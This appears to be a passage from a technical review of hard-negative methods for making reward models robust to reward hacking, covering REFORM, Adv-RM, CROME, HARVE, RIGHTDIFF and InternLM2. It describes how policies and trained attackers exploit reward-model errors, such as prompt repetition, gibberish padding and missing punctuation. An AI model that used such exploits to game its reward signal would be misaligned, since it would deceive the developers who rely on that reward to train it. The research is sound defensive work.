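CROME's lead over RRM also depends on which model does the rewriting. For reward models that read both responses together, CROME beat RRM by 5.3 points with Gemini as the rewriter and by 2.6 points with the smaller Gemma-3-27B. The weaker rewriter thus halved the lead, although Srivastava and colleagues take the 2.6-point result as a sign that the gain comes from the causal method.

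CROME's evaluation used best-of-N selection and didn't include training a policy. GPT-4 compared the responses CROME selected with those an ordinary reward model selected. CROME won 28% and lost 14% of comparisons at N = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at N = 32. The rest were ties. CROME won about two-thirds of the decided comparisons at both values of N, so its higher win rate at N = 32 reflects fewer ties, not a growing advantage. On a safety test, the responses it selected complied with fewer harmful requests and refused harmless ones at a similar rate.

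*RMBoost* (2024) has a language model write one response, picks a preference label, and then tells the model to write a second response that is better or worse than the first, to match the label. This avoids the noise of labelling finished pairs, but the label is correct only if the model follows that instruction.

### Searching with the reward model

A language model that corrupts answers has to guess which mistakes the reward model will miss. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to find them. Their method, REFORM, first trains a policy $\pi^-$ on preference pairs with reversed labels, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, the method considers the policy's five most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

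$$r(x,y_{\le i})+\alpha\log\pi^-(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

where $y_{\le i}$ is the response so far and $\alpha$ determines how much fluency counts. The result should be bad, because a bad policy proposed every token, but it should still score highly. The search relies on scores for unfinished responses, which are only a rough guide because reward models train on complete ones.

REFORM also uses a policy trained on the original labels to search for good responses that score too low. One prompt was a request for ways to attack a bank's computers and manipulate market prices. Both responses in the dataset gave advice on the attack and scored 3.28 and 2.08. REFORM produced a refusal with odd capital letters, which scored −1.21.

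The method builds these variants from the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss, which are the easiest pairs in the dataset. Pathmanathan and Huang cite their earlier evidence that such pairs strongly influence the reward model. They keep a bad variant if it outscores the original chosen response, and a good variant if it scores below the original rejected one. HH-RLHF grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, which is two new pairs for each one selected. Either every variant passed the filter, or Pathmanathan and Huang calculated the total before filtering.

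The REFORM experiments used Mistral reward models with 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. The test responses were then padded, or their harmful words were capitalised, repeated or misspelled. On average, REFORM's rankings changed less than those of an ordinary reward model or RRM, though it did slightly worse with capitalised words. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs, the standard error is about 2 points, so both falls could be due to chance.

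Gemini judged answers from policies trained on BeaverTails with PPO or DPO to be about as harmless as before or slightly more so. This suggests that REFORM does no damage. But Pathmanathan and Huang stopped PPO early and compared only the finished policies, so their results don't show whether reward hacking would have begun later.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* tests that more directly. Its method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker, a separate policy whose reward is

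$$R_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}R_1-\lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1>T(x)\\ R_1-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is the score from a second reward model, and $T(x)$ is the average $R_1$ score of ordinary responses to the prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a response with $R_1$ below $T(x)$ always earns less than one above it. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that the first model scores above average and the second scores very low.

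The reward is the first model's score minus $\lambda$ times the second model's score, with $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. Suppose response A scores 3 on the first model and 1 on the second, while response B scores 0.5 and −1. With $\lambda=1$, A gets a higher reward than B, 2 against 1.5, although both models give A a good score. With $\lambda=10$, A gets −7 and B gets 10.5. Giving the two models equal weight cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

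Adv-RM keeps responses for which the difference between the models' scores is unusually large and pairs each with an ordinary response that scored above average. Each round adds about 1,000 such pairs and retrains from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

The policy results are the best evidence for hard negatives. In an experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, Adv-RM raised the peak gold reward only slightly but greatly reduced the later decline. Among 8-billion-parameter policies trained against reward models built on HelpSteer2-Preference, those using Adv-RM kept improving on their starting model for two to three times as many steps as those using an ordinary reward model. RRM also performed well, but its training was less stable. The RewardBench average rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so benchmark accuracy barely reflected the benefit. Two rounds of Adv-RM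 used about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

### The policy's own outputs

An attacker may find reward model errors that a normal policy would never trigger. The policy being trained produces the responses that the reward model has to score, so its outputs are a natural place to look for hard negatives.

InternLM2's developers used hard negatives in two ways. When they detected a form of reward hacking, they added preference pairs that showed it. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report*, 20 to 100 such pairs were enough to suppress that pattern significantly. In a slower process, they collected human comparisons of responses from their newest and most capable models to make the reward model more reliable among high-scoring responses. Over several cycles, they gathered thousands of new pairs from the two processes and combined them with all their earlier comparisons.

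The claim about 20 to 100 pairs is a report from practice, but controlled experiments give some idea of what so few pairs can do. Zhang and colleagues' reward model needed at most about 100 pairs to learn to favour lists, so a similar number could plausibly teach it the opposite.

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) found a weaker effect. They built 1,203 pairs of sound and hacked responses, including 784 about law, policy and compliance, in which the hacked response might cite a fake authority or omit a necessary caveat. They fine-tuned eight reward models on a fifth of the 784 pairs, or about 20 for each of eight kinds of hack, mixed with five times as many ordinary pairs. Average accuracy on the three or four kinds that each model had handled worst rose from 62% to 70%. Legal errors are probably harder to learn than a repeated phrase or excessive formatting, and stronger fine-tuning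 might have achieved more, but 20 pairs per kind of hack aren't always enough.

### Pairs the model sometimes gets right

Existing datasets also contain comparisons that a reward model doesn't yet judge reliably. Chen and colleagues looked for these when training RIGHTDIFF, a generative reward model whose verdict on the same pair can vary between attempts. They first trained it on 50,000 written assessments, then had it judge each remaining pair eight times. They kept the pairs that it judged correctly two to six times and used 5,000 of these for reinforcement learning.

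The reinforcement learning algorithm compares the rewards of several attempts at the same pair, so a pair provides a training signal only when those attempts earn different rewards.

The filter also removes many mislabelled pairs, since a good model will disagree with a wrong label nearly every time. If the model agrees with a pair's label only 5% of the time, the pair has a 6% chance of passing, compared with 93% for a near-tie on which it agrees half the time. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk from mislabelled pairs earlier by discarding pairs on which a much larger model disagreed with the label. Focal loss, by contrast, gives full weight to pairs that the model confidently misranks.

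The ablations show that hard pairs alone don't prevent shortcuts. They don't show how much the filter helps, because they change the reward and keep the same kind of pairs. The table's last column is the share of correct verdicts whose stated reasons didn't match reference evidence prepared by the larger model.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct without matching reasons |
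|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Rewards for verdict and reasons added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% |
| Rewards for verdict and reasons multiplied | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

When training rewarded only the verdict, accuracy rose on RewardBench but fell on RM-Bench, and unsupported verdicts nearly doubled. Multiplying the verdict reward by the reward for the reasons fixed this, because good reasons then earned no reward if the verdict was wrong.

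Chen and colleagues also used RIGHTDIFF to label pairs for DPO. Training on these pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.2% to 42.5%, compared with 41.5% when a Skywork reward model labeled the pairs. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives a policy little opportunity to search for errors in the reward model, so these results are weak evidence about reward hacking.

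### Editing the score layer

HARVE uses hard negatives without retraining the reward model. For each targeted kind of hack, Liu and colleagues take the pairs that the model misranks and average the difference between the final vectors of the hacked and sound responses. This gives one direction per kind of hack. They then change the weights of the score layer to

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha P w$$

where $P w$ is the part of $w$ that lies along those directions and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

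Suppose $w=(0.5, 1)$ and the hacking direction is $(1,0)$. A sound response with the vector $(1,2)$ scores 2.5, and a hacked one with the vector $(3,1.8)$ scores 3.3. With $\alpha=1$, the weights become $(0,1)$ and the scores become 2.0 and 1.8, so the sound response now ranks first.

Across the eight reward models, HARVE raised average accuracy on the targeted hacks from 62% to 86%, compared with 70% for fine-tuning. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons rose for seven of the eight, but Liu and colleagues had used RM-Bench when choosing $\alpha$. The gains were also uneven. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Hard accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on chat but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

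Editing the score layer can't help when the network gives a right and a wrong answer nearly the same vector, because no choice of $w$ would separate their scores by much. Liu and colleagues also did not train a policy against the edited models. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also start from a small set of hacked responses. They use these responses to identify the features that inflate a policy's reward, then retrain the policy without rewarding those features.

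### Negatives that aren't worse

A false negative is a response that a method labels as rejected although it is as good as the chosen one. Adv-RM labels its attacks automatically, so its researchers asked people to check 50 pairs for each of three public reward models. These people also checked responses from ordinary policies trained for three times the optimal length. The table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the response the reward model scored lower.

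| Reward model | Adv-RM attacks | Over-optimised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% |

For the largest model, people did not support about one in five of the automatic labels. Treating the over-optimised policy's responses as rejected would have been much worse, because most were decent answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A developer who mines a policy's own outputs therefore needs someone to compare those outputs, as in InternLM2's slower process.

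A language model is not always a good substitute for people in checking hard negatives. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, so filtering with it would have discarded most of the valid hard negatives. Disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold reward for the attacker's responses but only −0.05 for ordinary ones, so it is useful only in extreme cases.

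As the reward model improves, false negatives make up a larger share of the pairs it misranks, as mislabelled pairs do in an ordinary dataset, so checking matters more in later rounds. Checking against known answers is safest where they exist. Otherwise, people can review the pairs, as law students supervised by attorneys did for HARVE. Pathmanathan and Huang used REFORM's variants without such a check, but suggest collecting human preferences on them.

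### Cues left by the method

If the rewritten answer is always rejected, a reward model can rank the new pairs correctly just by recognising the rewriting. Adv-RM runs this risk because the attacker's response is the rejected one in every pair. Using more than about 1,000 of its pairs made the final policy worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on examples that are too similar.

One remedy is to use generated text for both preferred and rejected responses. REFORM pairs its garbled good responses with worse ones and its garbled bad responses with better ones, so garbling doesn't predict the label. CROME's upgraded and degraded answers do something similar, and its pairs labeled as ties discourage the model from using any remaining cues. When Srivastava and colleagues left out the ties, the reward model did worse than every version trained with them, both on RewardBench and on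 a benchmark that rewords its examples without changing their meaning. The ties may also have discouraged the model from using cues already in UltraFeedback, so the test can't show how many of the cues came from the rewriting.

Matching the two responses on surface features such as length also helps. HARVE's hacked legal responses are on average only 1% longer than the sound ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs instead add a stylistic feature to only the rejected response.

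### Forgetting ordinary pairs

Training only on hard negatives can make a reward model much less accurate on ordinary pairs. On BeaverTails, the original REFORM reward model ranked 68.8% of ordinary test pairs correctly. Fine-tuning it on the new hard-negative pairs alone reduced this to 51.5%, which is almost chance. Adding a penalty for changing the network's final vectors raised accuracy only to 52.3%, while retraining from scratch on the old and new pairs together gave 67.0%.

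Retraining takes less compute than the search. In Adv-RM's experiments, retraining took about 32 GPU-hours, while training the attacker took 192. A developer fine-tuning an existing model can mix in ordinary pairs. With five ordinary pairs to every hard negative, none of HARVE's eight fine-tuned models became less accurate on hacks that the fine-tuning didn't target. HARVE's own edit lowered that accuracy in three of the eight models, by up to 1.9 points, although the paper reports an improvement in all eight.

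### Hacks outside the mined set

A reward model can still have other errors after training fixes the ones a search found. Adv-RM found a different weakness in each public reward model it attacked. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a developer can't rely on a shared list of known hacks.

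The formula for the attacker's reward also makes Adv-RM tend to miss errors that the two reward models share, including many caused by skewed data. Suppose a padded answer scores 2 on both models because they learned the same length bias from the same dataset. With $\lambda=10$, the attacker's reward is $2-20=-18$, so training steers it away from such answers. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. However, answers from policies trained with Adv-RM grew little in length, so the method may still reduce some shared biases indirectly.

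A policy can also replace a corrected error with another one, as Lamparth and colleagues' policy did when it became more confident after they penalised length. Repeating the search catches some of these changes, and InternLM2's fresh human comparisons can catch errors that an automatic search wasn't designed to find. Pathmanathan and Huang doubt that any search through text could cover every variant of a response. They think strong guarantees would require methods that work on the network's internal vectors.
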